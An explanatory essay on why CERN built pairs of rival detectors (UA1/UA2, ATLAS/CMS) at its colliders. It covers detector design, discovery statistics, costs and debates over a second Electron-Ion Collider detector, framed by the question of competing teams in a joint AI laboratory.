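# Why CERN funds two rival detectors, and whether a joint AI laboratory should have competing teams

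## Colliders, detectors and what counts as a discovery

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, builds and runs accelerators, machines that bring subatomic particles close to the speed of light so that physicists can study their collisions. At each of two accelerators, CERN has hosted two teams that built separate detectors and searched for the same particles. UA1 and UA2 found the W and Z bosons in 1983, and ATLAS and CMS found the Higgs boson in 2012. People who propose a joint AI laboratory, where several states or companies would develop advanced AI together, often take CERN as their model, so they have reason to ask what a second team adds.

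### Making particles and recording them

The W, the Z and the Higgs are elementary particles that decay into lighter particles almost as soon as they form. Physicists therefore cannot collect them and have to make them in collisions. If a collision is energetic enough, it converts energy of motion into the mass of new particles, by Einstein's relation E = mc². This is why particle physicists measure energy and mass in the same unit, the GeV (giga-electronvolt). A proton has a mass of about 0.94 GeV, a W about 80, a Z about 91 and a Higgs boson about 125.

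A collider is an accelerator that makes two beams of particles meet head-on at a few chosen points. The older method, firing one beam at a stationary target, wastes most of the energy, because the debris has to carry the beam's momentum onwards and only the remainder can go into new particles. For a beam of energy E hitting a stationary proton of mass m, the usable energy is roughly √(2Em). A 270 GeV beam yields about 23 GeV that way, far short of a W. Two 270 GeV beams meeting head-on have no net momentum to preserve, so the whole 540 GeV is available, and 540 GeV is the figure that Wulz (2023), in *Memories from the W Boson Discovery*, gives for the CERN collider that produced the first Ws. (Protons have smaller constituents, and a collision between two of those gets only a share of the total, so the margin was less generous than it looks.)

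CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), works on the same principle in a ring 27 kilometres around. Magnets steer two beams in opposite directions, and the beams cross at four points, according to CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider*. CERN switched the LHC off on 29 June 2026 for an upgrade and plans to start the upgraded machine in 2030.

The W and the Z carry the weak force, one of the four fundamental forces, which causes some kinds of radioactivity and drives the reactions that keep the Sun burning. In the 1960s Sheldon Glashow, Abdus Salam and Steven Weinberg proposed that the weak force and electromagnetism are two forms of a single interaction. Their theory required three heavy carriers: a positive W, a negative W and a neutral Z. According to CERN's *W boson*, the W's mass depends on a further mechanism, and the Higgs boson should exist if that mechanism is real. Both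 of CERN's famous pairs of detectors were therefore looking for particles that most physicists already expected, which is an easier test of a second team than a surprise would be.

A detector is the apparatus around a collision point that records what comes out. CERN's *How a detector works* describes it as a series of layers, each for a different measurement. The trackers pick up small electrical signals along the path of each charged particle. A magnetic field bends the path, and a tighter curve means lower momentum. Next, dense layers called calorimeters stop most particles and measure the energy they give up. Muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron, pass through all these layers, so the muon chambers usually sit outermost. Neutrinos escape undetected, and physicists infer them from an imbalance called missing energy. If the recorded particles carry more momentum to one side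 of the beam than the other, something unrecorded must have gone the other way. ATLAS and CMS are general-purpose detectors, built to record nearly every kind of collision product.

None of these layers registers a W, a Z or a Higgs boson directly, so physicists infer each one from the lighter particles it decays into. A W may decay into an electron and a neutrino, so UA1 and UA2 looked for a lone, energetic electron and a lot of missing energy. CMS's *Detector Overview* names the decay into four muons as one of the clearest signatures of the Higgs. A pair of photons is another useful signature.

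Working backwards is mostly arithmetic. Energy and momentum survive the decay, so two photons with energies E₁ and E₂, flying apart at an angle θ, give the mass of whatever produced them:

m² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ)

Photon pairs from unrelated sources give masses spread over a wide range, while pairs from Higgs bosons all give masses near 125 GeV (in units where the speed of light is 1). A new particle therefore appears as a bump on an otherwise smooth curve, and the bump takes many events to form.

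### Background, chance and systematic error

Ordinary processes can also produce a lone electron or a pair of photons. Physicists call these look-alike events background, and they have to remove a great deal of it when searching for a rare particle. CERN's *The search for the W boson* reports that UA1 and UA2 found a handful of possible Ws among several billion collisions.

Cowan (2026), in *Statistics for Particle Physicists*, gave CERN's summer students a small example of how a team decides whether it has found anything. A team counts events of a certain kind and observes five. It has calculated that background alone should produce 0.5 on average in the time available. Should it claim a discovery?

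Luck could explain the result. Rare, unconnected events follow the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of counting n events when the average is b equals e⁻ᵇbⁿ/n!. For b = 0.5, the probability of five or more events is one minus the combined probability of zero through four, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. Background alone would therefore produce an excess this large in about one run in 5,800. Such an excess is called a statistical fluctuation, and more data will reveal it. In a new run ten times as long, the team should count about five events if the first result was luck, and about fifty if a new particle caused it.

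Now suppose that other particles pass for electrons more often than the team's simulation allowed, so the true background averages one event instead of half of one. Five or more events would then turn up about once in 270 runs, some twenty times as often as the team believes. This is a systematic error, which comes from the apparatus, the method or the assumptions, and more data of the same kind do not remove it. More data can even make it look more like a discovery. In a run a hundred times as long, the team would expect 50 events and count about 100. It would calculate that chance produces such an excess less than once in a billion runs, even though there is no new particle.

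A single team can check whether a result is a fluctuation by waiting for more data, and a second detector at the same collider shortens the wait by adding its own data. Waiting does not fix a systematic error, however. A second team with other instruments and its own estimate of the background might avoid the first team's mistake, but how reliably it does so depends on its independence, the degree to which its errors are unrelated to the first team's.

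### What three and five sigma mean

Physicists usually quote the statistical significance of an excess in sigma, the number of standard deviations above the mean of a bell curve at which a result would be equally improbable. Cowan's five events, where half an event was expected, amount to about 3.6 sigma. By convention, three sigma counts as "evidence" and five as a "discovery". Three sigma corresponds to a probability of 0.00135, or about 1 in 740. Five sigma corresponds to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 1 in 3.5 million, which Lyons (2023), in *Five sigma revisited*, likens to calling 22 coin tosses correctly in a row.

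One in 3.5 million is the chance that background alone would produce an excess at least that large, not the chance that the particle does not exist. Estimating the second chance also requires weighing how plausible the particle was beforehand, which physicists do whether or not they write it down. Cowan (2013) observes in *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* that most of them would have bet on the Higgs boson well before the direct evidence came in. By contrast, the CMS physicist Bob Cousins recalls in Symmetry's *New discovery or just another bump* that few people seemed to believe one experiment's six-sigma report of neutrinos travelling faster than light, which turned out to be wrong.

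Five sigma is a much stricter threshold than those used in medicine or psychology, where researchers often accept a probability of 1 in 20. One reason is that physicists search in many places at once, such as across a wide range of masses, which gives them more chances to find a random fluctuation. In Cowan's account, allowing for this "look-elsewhere effect" reduced the ATLAS signal for the Higgs from 5.9 sigma to 5.1. Physicists are also wary because, as Lyons notes, many three- and four-sigma effects have disappeared when more data came in.

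Systematic error is probably the better reason for a high threshold. Lyons points out that if systematic uncertainty dominates a measurement and the team has estimated it at half its true size, a three-sigma effect will look like a six-sigma one. He worries more about sources of error that the analysts have not thought of. Cowan doubts that a high threshold is the right way to guard against systematic error. He argues that at around three sigma, provided the team has allowed reasonably for the look-elsewhere effect, people stop asking whether an excess is a fluctuation and ask whether it is new physics or an uncontrolled systematic effect, which sigma does not measure. If he is right, a five-sigma result from a single detector can leave the more serious doubt unresolved, and a second detector has some chance of settling it.

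### Collaborations and their host

A collaboration is the team of physicists and institutes that builds and runs one detector and publishes its results jointly. According to Wells (2024), in *Large Collaborative international scientific endeavours and open science*, it begins when a group of interested physicists proposes an apparatus. Once they have approval, they formally establish the collaboration, and their home institutes commit to supporting them. According to ATLAS's *The Collaboration*, ATLAS has over 5,500 members from more than 170 institutions in 40 countries. CMS has more than 6,000 members. Dominique Raynaud counted 2,932 authors on the ATLAS paper that reported the Higgs boson and 2,898 on the CMS one.

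A spokesperson leads each collaboration, coordinating its work and representing it to outsiders, including CERN. At ATLAS, a board elects the spokesperson every two years, and nobody may serve more than two terms. Anadi Canepa, the CMS spokesperson since January 2026, joined ATLAS in 2008 and moved to CMS in 2015, so the two teams draw on some of the same people.

CERN only partly funds the two detectors. Wells explains that since the 1980s CERN has paid for the accelerators mainly from its own budget, which its member states supply, while institutes from member and non-member states have built the detectors, largely by contributing components. The institutes, typically including CERN, also share the running costs. CERN's general conditions for experiments (CERN, 2008) set out its separate role as host. It provides particle beams, space in the experimental halls, cranes, electricity, cooling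 water and some central computing, normally free of charge. The institutes supply and operate the detector, keep ownership of it, pay their own staff, and remove the equipment at the end.

CERN also decides which experiments it hosts. A committee of independent experts reviews each proposal, the Research Board approves or rejects it, and the Council, made up of the member states, takes the final decision. An approved collaboration can organise itself as it likes within the terms it has signed.

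### The two pairs

UA1 and UA2 stood underground along the Super Proton Synchrotron, an accelerator that CERN converted between 1978 and 1981 to collide protons with antiprotons, their antimatter counterparts. CERN approved both experiments in 1978, and they began taking data in 1981. UA1 had around 130 physicists and a detector of 2,000 tonnes. UA2 had some 50 scientists and a detector a tenth of the size, according to CERN's *The end of the alphabet*. CERN announced the discovery of the W particle in January 1983 and of the Z in May.

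ATLAS and CMS stand at two of the LHC's four crossing points. The LHC circulated its first beams in 2008 and produced its first collisions in 2009. The two collaborations announced the Higgs boson on 4 July 2012. The ATLAS detector is 44 metres long and 25 metres high and weighs 7,000 tonnes. The ATLAS collaboration has about 3,000 scientific authors, about sixty times as many as UA2 had.

Two successes do not establish that either discovery needed a second detector. The case for a second team depends on how often one has caught an error that the first would have left uncorrected, and on whether rivals help each other get results sooner or only rush each other into mistakes. A second team also uses money and skilled people that could have gone to the first detector, so its contribution has to justify both. Whether the arrangement would work in an AI laboratory is harder to say. Two detectors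 can record collisions from the same beams at the same time, but two AI teams would have to divide the laboratory's compute, the computing power for training, testing and running models, and each team might build something dangerous.

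## How CERN came to fund detectors in pairs, and what the second one costs

CERN chose a pair of detectors in 1978 and again in 1993. In 1978 its managers hesitated over the money, then added a small, cheap detector to a large one. In 1993 a committee picked two large detectors of nearly equal cost from among rival designs.

### UA1, UA2 and the proposal CERN turned down

In 1976 the physicists Carlo Rubbia, David Cline and Peter McIntyre proposed adding a source of antiprotons to an existing accelerator and colliding the antiprotons with protons to produce the W and Z particles. CERN took up the idea, partly because Rubbia might otherwise have taken it to Fermilab, the American laboratory near Chicago. *The Discovery of the W and Z Particles* (Di Lella and Rubbia, 2015) dates CERN's approval of the collider to 28 May 1978 and of Rubbia's detector, UA1, to 29 June.

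Another group had proposed a simpler detector for a second crossing point. Di Lella, a member of the group, recalls in *Remembering the W discovery* (2023) that CERN put the plan on hold for lack of money. At the end of 1978, Samuel Ting, who had shared the Nobel Prize two years earlier, proposed a different experiment for the same place, with heavy material around the beam to absorb everything except muons. This would have worked well for a Z that decayed into two muons, since both would have come through, but badly for a W that decayed into a muon and a neutrino, because the absorber would have stopped most of the particles needed to work out the missing energy.

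CERN rejected Ting's proposal, in an atmosphere Di Lella remembers as tense, and approved UA2 that December. Before the decision, Léon Van Hove, who ran CERN jointly with John Adams, questioned three of UA2's founders in his office. Darriulat (2003), one of the three, thought Van Hove wanted to check "that we were not clowns".

CERN also required UA2 to cost significantly less than UA1. *The W and Z particles* (Darriulat, 2004) puts UA2's final cost at one third of UA1's. UA1 cost about 30 million Swiss francs, according to *When CERN saw the end of the alphabet* (Denegri, 2003), so UA2 must have cost about 10 million.

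According to Darriulat, CERN approved UA2 to give UA1 some competition. Some of CERN's managers also distrusted Rubbia, and many physicists distrusted his schedule. Denegri, who worked on UA1, remembers general disbelief that anyone could build such a complicated detector in time. UA2, a simpler detector at the next crossing point, was therefore insurance, whether or not anyone gave that as the reason for approving it.

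If insurance had been the main aim, though, there was a case for Ting's detector. Nobody knew how much stray radiation the converted accelerator would produce. By Darriulat's account, Ting's apparatus could have run in almost any conditions, UA1's central tracker needed very clean ones, and UA2 was somewhere in between. Ting's detector was therefore the best protection against high radiation, but UA2 would give a much better second look at the W. The collider turned out to be exceedingly clean, so UA2 was the better choice.

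### What UA2 left out

UA1 was a general-purpose detector. UA2's designers concentrated on electrons from W and Z decays and gave up much of the rest. Di Lella and Rubbia describe the main parts of both.

| | UA1 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet | One large magnet enclosing the tracker, with a field of 0.7 tesla across the beam | No field in the central region; a ring of twelve coils towards each end |
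| Tracking | Wire chambers 5.8 metres long, recording up to 180 points on a track | Small chambers close around the beam pipe, with a tungsten layer to help identify electrons |
| Calorimeter | Central electromagnetic part in 48 sections, each wrapping halfway round the beam | Central part in 240 small cells, all pointing towards the collision point |
| Muons | Drift tubes surrounding the magnet | None |
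| Physicists | About 130 | About 60 |

UA2, the cheaper detector, measured the energy of electrons as well as UA1 did. The typical error, as a fraction of the electron's energy E in GeV, was 0.15/√E in UA1 and 0.14/√E in UA2. At 40 GeV, roughly the energy of an electron from a W, those errors are 2.4 and 2.2 per cent. UA2's small cells also made it better at measuring jets, the narrow sprays of particles that quarks produce. Darriulat reports that UA2 measured the masses of the W and the Z more accurately too.

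UA2 cost one third as much as UA1, and the savings limited what it could check. It could fully check one kind of evidence from UA1, but it could not confirm anything that UA1 saw in muons. According to CERN's *UA2*, the detector could also tell positive particles from negative ones only in limited regions, because that takes a magnetic field.

CERN dug an underground hall for each detector, which, as Europhysics News (1983) noted, allowed the two experiments to take data simultaneously.

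CERN's next collider, the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP), opened in 1989 with four general-purpose detectors, ALEPH, DELPHI, L3 and OPAL. By then it was normal to have more than one. In *Motivation for Two Detectors at a Particle Physics Collider*, Grannis and Montgomery (2023) list the major colliders since about 1980 and find two or more general-purpose detectors at almost all of them, counting some pairs that worked at separate but similar machines. Both men worked on DØ, the second detector at Fermilab's Tevatron collider, so they are not neutral, but the list is easy to check. The Electron-Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York State is a recent exception, as its planners have deferred a second detector because they lack the funds.

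### Four designs for the LHC

The teams that hoped to work at the LHC began competing years before CERN approved any detector. In March 1992 more than 600 physicists met at Evian-les-Bains to hear the first proposals. According to CERN Courier's *Early days* (2008), which reprints reports from the time, four teams presented large detectors for proton collisions. The ASCOT and EAGLE teams planned to measure muons with toroids, magnets whose field circles the beam. The CMS and L3+1 teams preferred solenoids, cylindrical coils whose field runs along the beam. The L3+1 team proposed to convert LEP's L3 detector and raise it 120 centimetres to meet the new beams.

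The LHC had room for about two detectors. Its beams could in principle collide at eight points around the ring, but LEP's detectors occupied four of them, and CERN needed a fifth for cleaning the beams and a sixth for disposing of them. That left two free points, plus whatever could be fitted into the LEP halls. CERN had already proposed two large proton experiments in its 1991 design study, Europhysics News reported. Money also limited the number. CERN Courier's *Towards a Higgs boson* (2013) says everyone understood, though nobody spelt it out, that resources would allow only two general-purpose detectors.

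The four teams therefore had good reason to merge. ASCOT and EAGLE, which shared a type of magnet, combined to form ATLAS. Observers expected CMS and L3+1 to merge as well, but they submitted separate plans. When letters of intent (outline proposals) fell due on 1 October 1992, three teams were competing for two places.

A new review panel, the LHC Committee, appointed referees, who met the teams in seven rounds of what CERN Courier calls intense encounters. In June 1993 the committee provisionally recommended that ATLAS and CMS prepare full technical proposals, and L3+1 dropped out. The letters of intent had often listed several options for each component. The collaborations now had to choose, and some groups abandoned instruments they had spent years developing. ATLAS and CMS submitted their technical proposals in December 1994 and won approval for them in 1996. On 1 July 1997 the director-general,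 Chris Llewellyn Smith, formally approved construction, with a ceiling of 475 million Swiss francs for materials. This was more than five years after Evian, whereas UA2 had been approved in about six months.

In both cases, physicists competed before approval as well as after it. Competing before approval costs little, because teams compete with drawings, simulations and prototypes, and it helps a laboratory choose a good design. But it cannot reveal errors in published results. By then, the losing team has dispersed or joined the winners, and only another working detector can repeat the measurement.

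### How ATLAS and CMS spread the technical risk

The designers of ATLAS and CMS expected an average of about 20 collisions each time two bunches of protons crossed, which would happen every 25 billionths of a second. Nobody had dealt with such conditions before, so the designers had to rely heavily on simulation to judge which instruments would work.

They also knew that if the Higgs boson was light, the natural spread in its mass would be less than 0.01 GeV, far too narrow for any detector to resolve. The width of the bump in the data would therefore depend entirely on the precision of the instruments. A narrower bump is easier to detect because it sits on less background. Halving the width halves the background underneath, and since the random variation in the background is proportional to its square root, the significance of the signal rises by a factor of about √2, or 1.4.

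ATLAS and CMS pursued that precision in different ways, beginning with the magnets. ATLAS has eight superconducting toroid coils, each 25 metres long, outside its calorimeters. Muons bend in this outer field after the calorimeters have stopped nearly everything else, so ATLAS could measure them well even if debris overwhelmed the inner tracker. The toroids take up a lot of space, which leaves the tracker with a modest volume and a thin 2-tesla solenoid. CMS has a single 4-tesla solenoid large enough to hold both the tracker and the calorimeters. Its stronger field bends muons sharply over a short distance, so CMS is less than half as long as ATLAS, although at 12,500 tonnes it is much heavier.

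ATLAS uses thin gas-filled tubes called straws for most of its tracker. They record many points along each track and help distinguish electrons from other particles, and a broken wire disables only one straw. Near the collision point, silicon sensors measure positions more precisely. The CMS team planned to combine silicon with gas chambers but built the whole tracker from silicon, which nobody had done before. The CMS tracker records fewer points and locates each one more precisely, but the silicon slightly deflects particles as they pass through.

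The calorimeters also differ. ATLAS measures electrons and photons with layers of lead, folded like an accordion, in liquid argon. Only the argon produces a signal, so the instrument measures a sample of the energy and the team calculates the total from it. CMS uses lead tungstate crystals, which both stop the particles and produce the signal. Grannis and Montgomery remark that getting good precision from one crystal is straightforward, and that the challenge is controlling the temperature and humidity of thousands.

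A failure of the toroids or the crystals would have damaged one detector and left the other working. It is hard to tell how far anyone planned this. The toroid teams merged on their own initiative, and Europhysics News predicted one joint proposal for each type of magnet in June 1992, before the referees had anything to review. But the committee could have chosen both of the solenoid designs it received, and it kept the toroid instead. Both approaches worked, and Grannis and Montgomery find that the two detectors largely match in performance.

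### What the second detector added to the bill

CERN's *LHC the guide* (2017) gives the material cost, which covers equipment but not salaries, as 540 million francs for ATLAS and 500 million for CMS. If the 1997 ceiling applied to each detector and used the same prices, ATLAS exceeded it by 14 per cent and CMS by 5 per cent.

CERN lists 3,756 million for the accelerator and its underground areas, about 1,500 million for all the LHC detectors, and 83 million for its own share of the computing, which adds up to about 5,339 million. Without CMS the total would have been about 4,839 million, so the second general-purpose detector raised the material cost of the whole programme by about 10 per cent.

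That estimate may leave out some of the cost of the hall that houses CMS. CERN gives a single figure of 493 million for its contribution to detectors and their halls. If none of this money were in the 1,500 million and CMS had received half of it, the second detector would have added 747 million to a programme of 5,085 million, or 15 per cent. The true figure is surely lower, because four large detectors shared the 493 million.

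Salaries are a bigger omission. An older CERN table includes the laboratory's own staff, who cost 1,224 million francs for the accelerator and 869 million for the detectors. Including them raises CERN's spending on the accelerator by about a third over materials alone, and almost triples its spending on detectors. The table does not cover the outside institutes' staff. If the institutes spent as much on staff per franc of equipment as CERN did, which is only a guess, CMS added about 17 per cent to the cost of the programme.

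The proportion was similar in 1978. Physics Today's *CERN builds proton–antiproton ring; Fermilab plans one* (1979) reported that the collider would cost about 91 million francs without detectors. UA1 brought the total to about 121 million, and UA2 added 10 million, or 8 per cent. CERN kept that figure low by demanding a cheap second detector. At the LHC, the second detector cost nearly as much as the first, but both cost little compared with the accelerator.

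These percentages depend on comparing the detector with an accelerator that CERN was going to build anyway. CMS looks much more expensive when compared with spending on general-purpose detectors alone, which it raised from 540 million to 1,040 million. The same 500 million could have gone into a better ATLAS or paid for an eighth of the accelerator. CERN could not simply have chosen either alternative, because most of the money for CMS came from outside institutes and was not under its control. CERN's own contribution, if it was about half of the 493 million, added only 6 per cent to the laboratory's material spending on the LHC.

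Even so, funding for the detectors was not entirely separate from funding for the accelerator. During the 1990s the leaders of ATLAS and CMS travelled the world looking for partners. According to CERN Courier, they sometimes competed with CERN, which wanted contributions from non-member states to finish the accelerator on time. They were fortunate that the United States cancelled its own giant collider, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993, which made a large group of American physicists available to both collaborations.

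### Sharing the beams and taking turns

The second detector is cheap mainly because it does not need a second accelerator. When two bunches cross at the LHC, about 200 billion protons pass through each other and at most 40 pairs collide. The rest keep circling the ring, 11,245 times a second, and meet other bunches at the other crossing points. The beams last for ten hours or more before the operators replace them.

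Running CMS reduces the number of collisions that ATLAS records by about 9 per cent, on a rough estimate from CERN's figures. Each beam starts with 2,808 bunches of 1.2 × 10¹¹ protons, or 3.4 × 10¹⁴ in all. At a billion collisions per second, one detector uses up 3.6 × 10¹³ protons from each beam in ten hours, about 11 per cent. The collision rate falls as the beams lose protons, so each detector lowers the other's rate. If collisions were the only cause of loss, the number that each detector records in ten hours would be proportional to 1/(1 + 0.11n), where n is the number of detectors. Adding a second detector therefore multiplies the first one's total by 1.11/1.22, or 0.91, and the two together record 1.8 times as many collisions as ATLAS would alone.

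CERN can run two detectors at once because the protons circulate and pass through both repeatedly. In the proposed International Linear Collider, two straight accelerators would fire electrons and positrons at each other, and each bunch would have only one chance to collide. Two detectors would have to take turns at the single collision point, so each would lose the beam time given to the other.

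When two detectors have to share beam time, the second adds to the cost without adding any data. Statistical significance grows roughly as the square root of the amount of data, so a signal that would reach five sigma in a single detector with all the beam time would reach only about 3.5 sigma in each of two detectors with half. A joint statistical analysis of the two results could bring it back to about five. For the extra money, the laboratory gets a backup if one detector breaks down and whatever protection the second team's independence gives against systematic error. Two AI teams that had to divide a fixed supply of compute would be in much the same position.

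Grannis and Montgomery report that an analysis for the linear collider nevertheless favoured two detectors. They give it one sentence and do not explain its reasoning, so it is weak evidence by itself. It does indicate that some physicists would pay for a second detector even if it recorded no extra collisions.

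## Three views of the second detector

Physicists who would pay for a second detector even if it recorded no extra collisions want more from it than data. Some want a check on what the first team publishes. Others expect two rival teams to do better work than one, or want a spare in case one design fails. The people who must find the money are more inclined to see a second detector as a luxury, to be added later if funds allow. One person can hold several of these views, as Grannis and Montgomery do in arguing for both the check and the rivalry.

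### A check on the first team

Grannis and Montgomery's paper grew out of a talk Montgomery gave to physicists who wanted a second detector at the Electron-Ion Collider (EIC), Brookhaven's planned machine for colliding electrons with protons and heavier nuclei. They start from the premise that every experiment gets some of its results wrong. In one of their examples, their own collaboration, DØ, conceded that physicists should disregard an earlier measurement.

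With a single experiment, nobody can tell which results are wrong, so all of them are open to some doubt. Suppose a collaboration gets one result in twenty wrong. If a second team with the same record repeats a measurement, and its errors are unrelated to the first team's, both will be wrong in only one case in 400. Even then, their results would agree only if both were wrong in the same way.

Grannis and Montgomery's argument also depends on an unstated premise, that nobody elsewhere can repeat the measurement. In most sciences, another laboratory can repeat a doubtful experiment. A large collider usually has no equal, and Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Allen Weeks Named Electron-Ion Collider Project Director* (2026) describes the EIC as one of a kind. Physicists at a different collider can sometimes look for the same effect, but if they find nothing, it may be because their beams are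 different. Only a second detector at the same collider can repeat the measurement under the same conditions.

Sceptics inside a collaboration of thousands may not be enough to check its results. Grannis and Montgomery say that the team producing a new result often includes doubters, who do some good. But a modern collaboration tries to speak with a common voice, which weakens the doubters' influence.

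In CERN's *The long hunt for the Higgs boson*, an essay written ten years after the discovery, a physicist who had worked on ATLAS since the late 1980s describes how hard it was to challenge an analysis from inside the collaboration. The physicist could not find time even to skim every draft paper that listed them as an author. The best moment to object was the meeting that approved an analysis, but nobody could attend every important meeting, and some had hundreds of participants. Anyone who objected later, when the paper was nearly ready, threatened a conference deadline and met resistance. A sceptic in the rival collaboration can avoid these obstacles by running a similar analysis on her own team's data and publishing the contrary result.

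A second team's agreement is valuable too. According to *Science Requirements and Detector Concepts for the Electron-Ion Collider* (2021), physicists usually become convinced of an exciting discovery only when two experiments with different systematic errors reach the same conclusion. If that is right, a laboratory with one detector may make a correct discovery and still wait years for people to believe it. Grannis and Montgomery add that when a second experiment lacks the equipment to repeat a surprising measurement, physicists at least know to treat the result as tentative.

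The ATLAS essay makes the strongest claim of the three, that whenever a laboratory plans a large new accelerator, its managers should do everything they can to equip it with two general-purpose detectors "of equivalent potential". It cites the Higgs discovery as evidence, and its author knows of no better justification in the history of the field. In the summer of 2011, the combined ATLAS and CMS data showed only insignificant fluctuations. There was a clear trend by the end of the year, and by July 2012 both teams had found a particle at about 125 GeV.

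The standard of "equivalent potential" would have ruled out UA2, which could not check anything that UA1 saw in muons. It also makes the second detector nearly as expensive as the first. Grannis and Montgomery also want the two detectors to run together for a substantial part of the collider's life, even if one starts later.

### A spur and a hedge

A second team can be useful even if neither team makes a mistake. Grannis and Montgomery believe that competition sped up some important results. They suspect that CDF, one of the two teams at Fermilab's Tevatron, finished one famous measurement quickly because the other team, DØ, had published first.

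Grannis and Montgomery attach more weight to the variety of methods, and suggest that it may be the greatest benefit of having more than one experiment, greater than any difference in hardware. At the LHC, for example, each team has to separate an interesting collision from the debris of others that happen at the same moment. Two separate groups may invent different algorithms for this, or different ways of calibrating their energy measurements. Once they publish, both can use whichever works better. A lone team might settle on the first method that worked and never discover a better one.

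In *A Second EIC Detector*, Kim, Wong and colleagues (2026) treat the second detector as a hedge against hardware problems. They point out that nobody can guarantee that a design will perform flawlessly, and that simulations made before a collider runs can only partly predict the conditions inside it. They propose that the second detector should differ from ePIC, the one already planned, so that a fault in one technology would not cripple the whole programme. It could, for instance, have a stronger magnet and a tracker that combines gas chambers with silicon.

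In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), the economist Richard Nelson worked out when this kind of hedging is worthwhile. A manager who needs something new can commit to the design that looks best, or she can start several, wait for better estimates, and then drop all but the best. Running designs in parallel makes sense when the early estimates are poor, because she would otherwise be likely to commit to the wrong one. It also helps if the early stages are cheap compared with the later ones, because she then wastes little on the designs she drops.

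A made-up example shows how the two conditions interact. Suppose several designs look equally good on paper, each with an expected cost of 100 million francs and a standard deviation of 30 million, and building a prototype of a design for 7 million reveals its true cost. If the costs follow a bell curve, the cheaper of two designs will cost about 83 million on average, the cheapest of three about 75 million and the cheapest of four about 69 million. The second prototype saves 17 million and the third about 8 million, but the fourth saves less than it costs, so the manager should build three. If the standard deviation were only 10 million, even the second prototype would save less than 6 million, and she should pick a design without building any.

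Nelson's reasoning applies well to the contest between the four LHC designs, since the teams competed with drawings and prototypes. It applies less well to two finished detectors, because his manager would have dropped the weaker design before the expensive stage. The argument for completing both is that the decisive test comes late. For instance, CERN could measure the stray radiation from its converted accelerator only by running it, and by then it had already paid for UA1 and UA2.

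At that stage the second detector works as insurance. If each detector has an independent chance q of failing outright, the chance that the first fails and the second saves the programme is q(1 − q). CMS added at least 10 per cent to the cost of the LHC programme. If the physics were worth exactly what the programme cost, a 10 per cent premium would pay for itself once q exceeded about one in nine. If the physics were worth three times as much, q would need to exceed only about one in 29. Nobody knows q, but failure rates like these do not seem far-fetched for a detector built on untried technology.

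A laboratory can also hedge by building the second detector later. Kim and colleagues looked for technologies that are too immature for ePIC but might be ready by the time a second detector is built. The precedent in *A second detector for the EIC* (Nadel-Turonski, 2025) is DØ, which arrived seven years after CDF and made a comparable contribution. Nadel-Turonski, one of the physicists leading the campaign for a second EIC detector, also wants it to do something new. Extra magnets would focus the outgoing beam to a second narrow point about 45 metres downstream, so that sensors could sit close enough to catch protons and nuclear fragments that barely leave the beam, many of which ePIC would miss. A detector with different strengths could answer questions that the first cannot, but the two detectors could not check each other's results on those questions.

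### A luxury

Few physicists seem to argue in print that a second detector is a bad idea. There is a serious case against it, but it is easier to find in budgets and schedules. A laboratory never has enough money for all the good experiments people propose, so it has to ask whether a second experiment on the same question is worth more than studying a new one.

The clearest current example is the EIC, where a panel reviewed three proposed detectors, chose one and suggested merging in ideas from the others, which led to ePIC. According to *The Present and Future of QCD* (2023), the panel also found a "strong case" for two detectors but expected the second to follow "when resources are available". Jim Yeck, who directed the project from 2020 until he retired in 2026, set out its limits in *EIC Project Planning Update*. The project should need no more than $300 million a year and less than $3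 billion in total, and it should deliver science within ten years of the closure of Brookhaven's previous collider. The accelerator made up more than 85 per cent of the work the US Department of Energy was funding.

Yeck did not oppose a second detector. In slides from May 2023 that Nadel-Turonski reproduces, he said it would come after the project was complete, the scientific case had to be compelling given the resources required, and other countries should make a significant contribution. His priority was to deliver the collider, which he expected to be a major challenge. That order seems sensible, because both detectors need the collider and a second one would be no use if paying for it delayed or stopped the collider's construction.

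Events in 2026 strengthened his case. In August, Brookhaven put the cost at $2.8 billion, $200 million below Yeck's ceiling, and planned to start construction on the site in early 2027. The SCAC Facilities Subcommittee, a panel advising the Department of Energy, was ranking proposed facilities for the next ten years "in a constrained budget environment". In November it placed the entire EIC among its longer-term projects, according to *时隔23年，美国能源部科学办公室迎来新任务清单* (许, 2026), a Chinese account of a story in *Science*. The panel cited a cost increase from $2.25 billion to $3.5 billion, not counting upgrades needed to reach the required beam intensity.

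The panel expected about $9 billion to be available for starting new projects over the decade, and it listed 16. Its near-term choices included a large detector to look for evidence that neutrinos are their own antiparticles. Money for a second EIC detector would have to compete with experiments like that, which would try to answer a question for the first time. The EIC's scientific director, Abhay Deshpande, said the project would not stop. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *The Electron-Ion Collider Is Driving Physics and Training Scientists* (2026), published the same month, described the collider as still about a decade from producing results. The second detector is further off. In *2nd detector WG report*, Nadel-Turonski (2026) told colleagues in July that the detector's details were not yet defined and that his group hoped to publish a short paper early in 2027.

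A second EIC detector would need collisions as well as money. Kim and colleagues explain that the two crossing points would share the collider's luminosity, the rate at which it can produce collisions, so whatever the second detector received would come largely from ePIC's share.

Belle II, at the SuperKEKB collider in Japan, shows that physicists can work without a direct rival. It studies particles containing bottom quarks, as its predecessor Belle did. Belle had a close competitor in BaBar, at a similar collider in California, but nobody built a successor to BaBar. Grannis and Montgomery treat Belle II as an exception to the usual practice, and note that LHCb, a specialised detector at the LHC, can partly substitute for a rival because it studies some of the same particles and can check some of the same measurements. Someone who thinks duplication is wasteful might prefer this arrangement,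 since each detector does work that the other cannot, and some results can still be checked without building a duplicate.

Supporters of a single detector also have other ways to catch mistakes, including blind analysis and internal review. In a blind analysis, a team fixes its method before looking at the data where the signal would appear. The team develops its selection on simulated events and on data from outside that region, so nobody can adjust the selection, even unconsciously, to make a chance excess look bigger. The ATLAS essay is enthusiastic about rival detectors, but it gives good evidence that both methods work. In 2011 a few small groups were too hasty and adjusted their selections in ways that enlarged a fluctuation. According to the essay, blinding, detailed checks of each background and gruelling reviews contained these episodes fairly easily.

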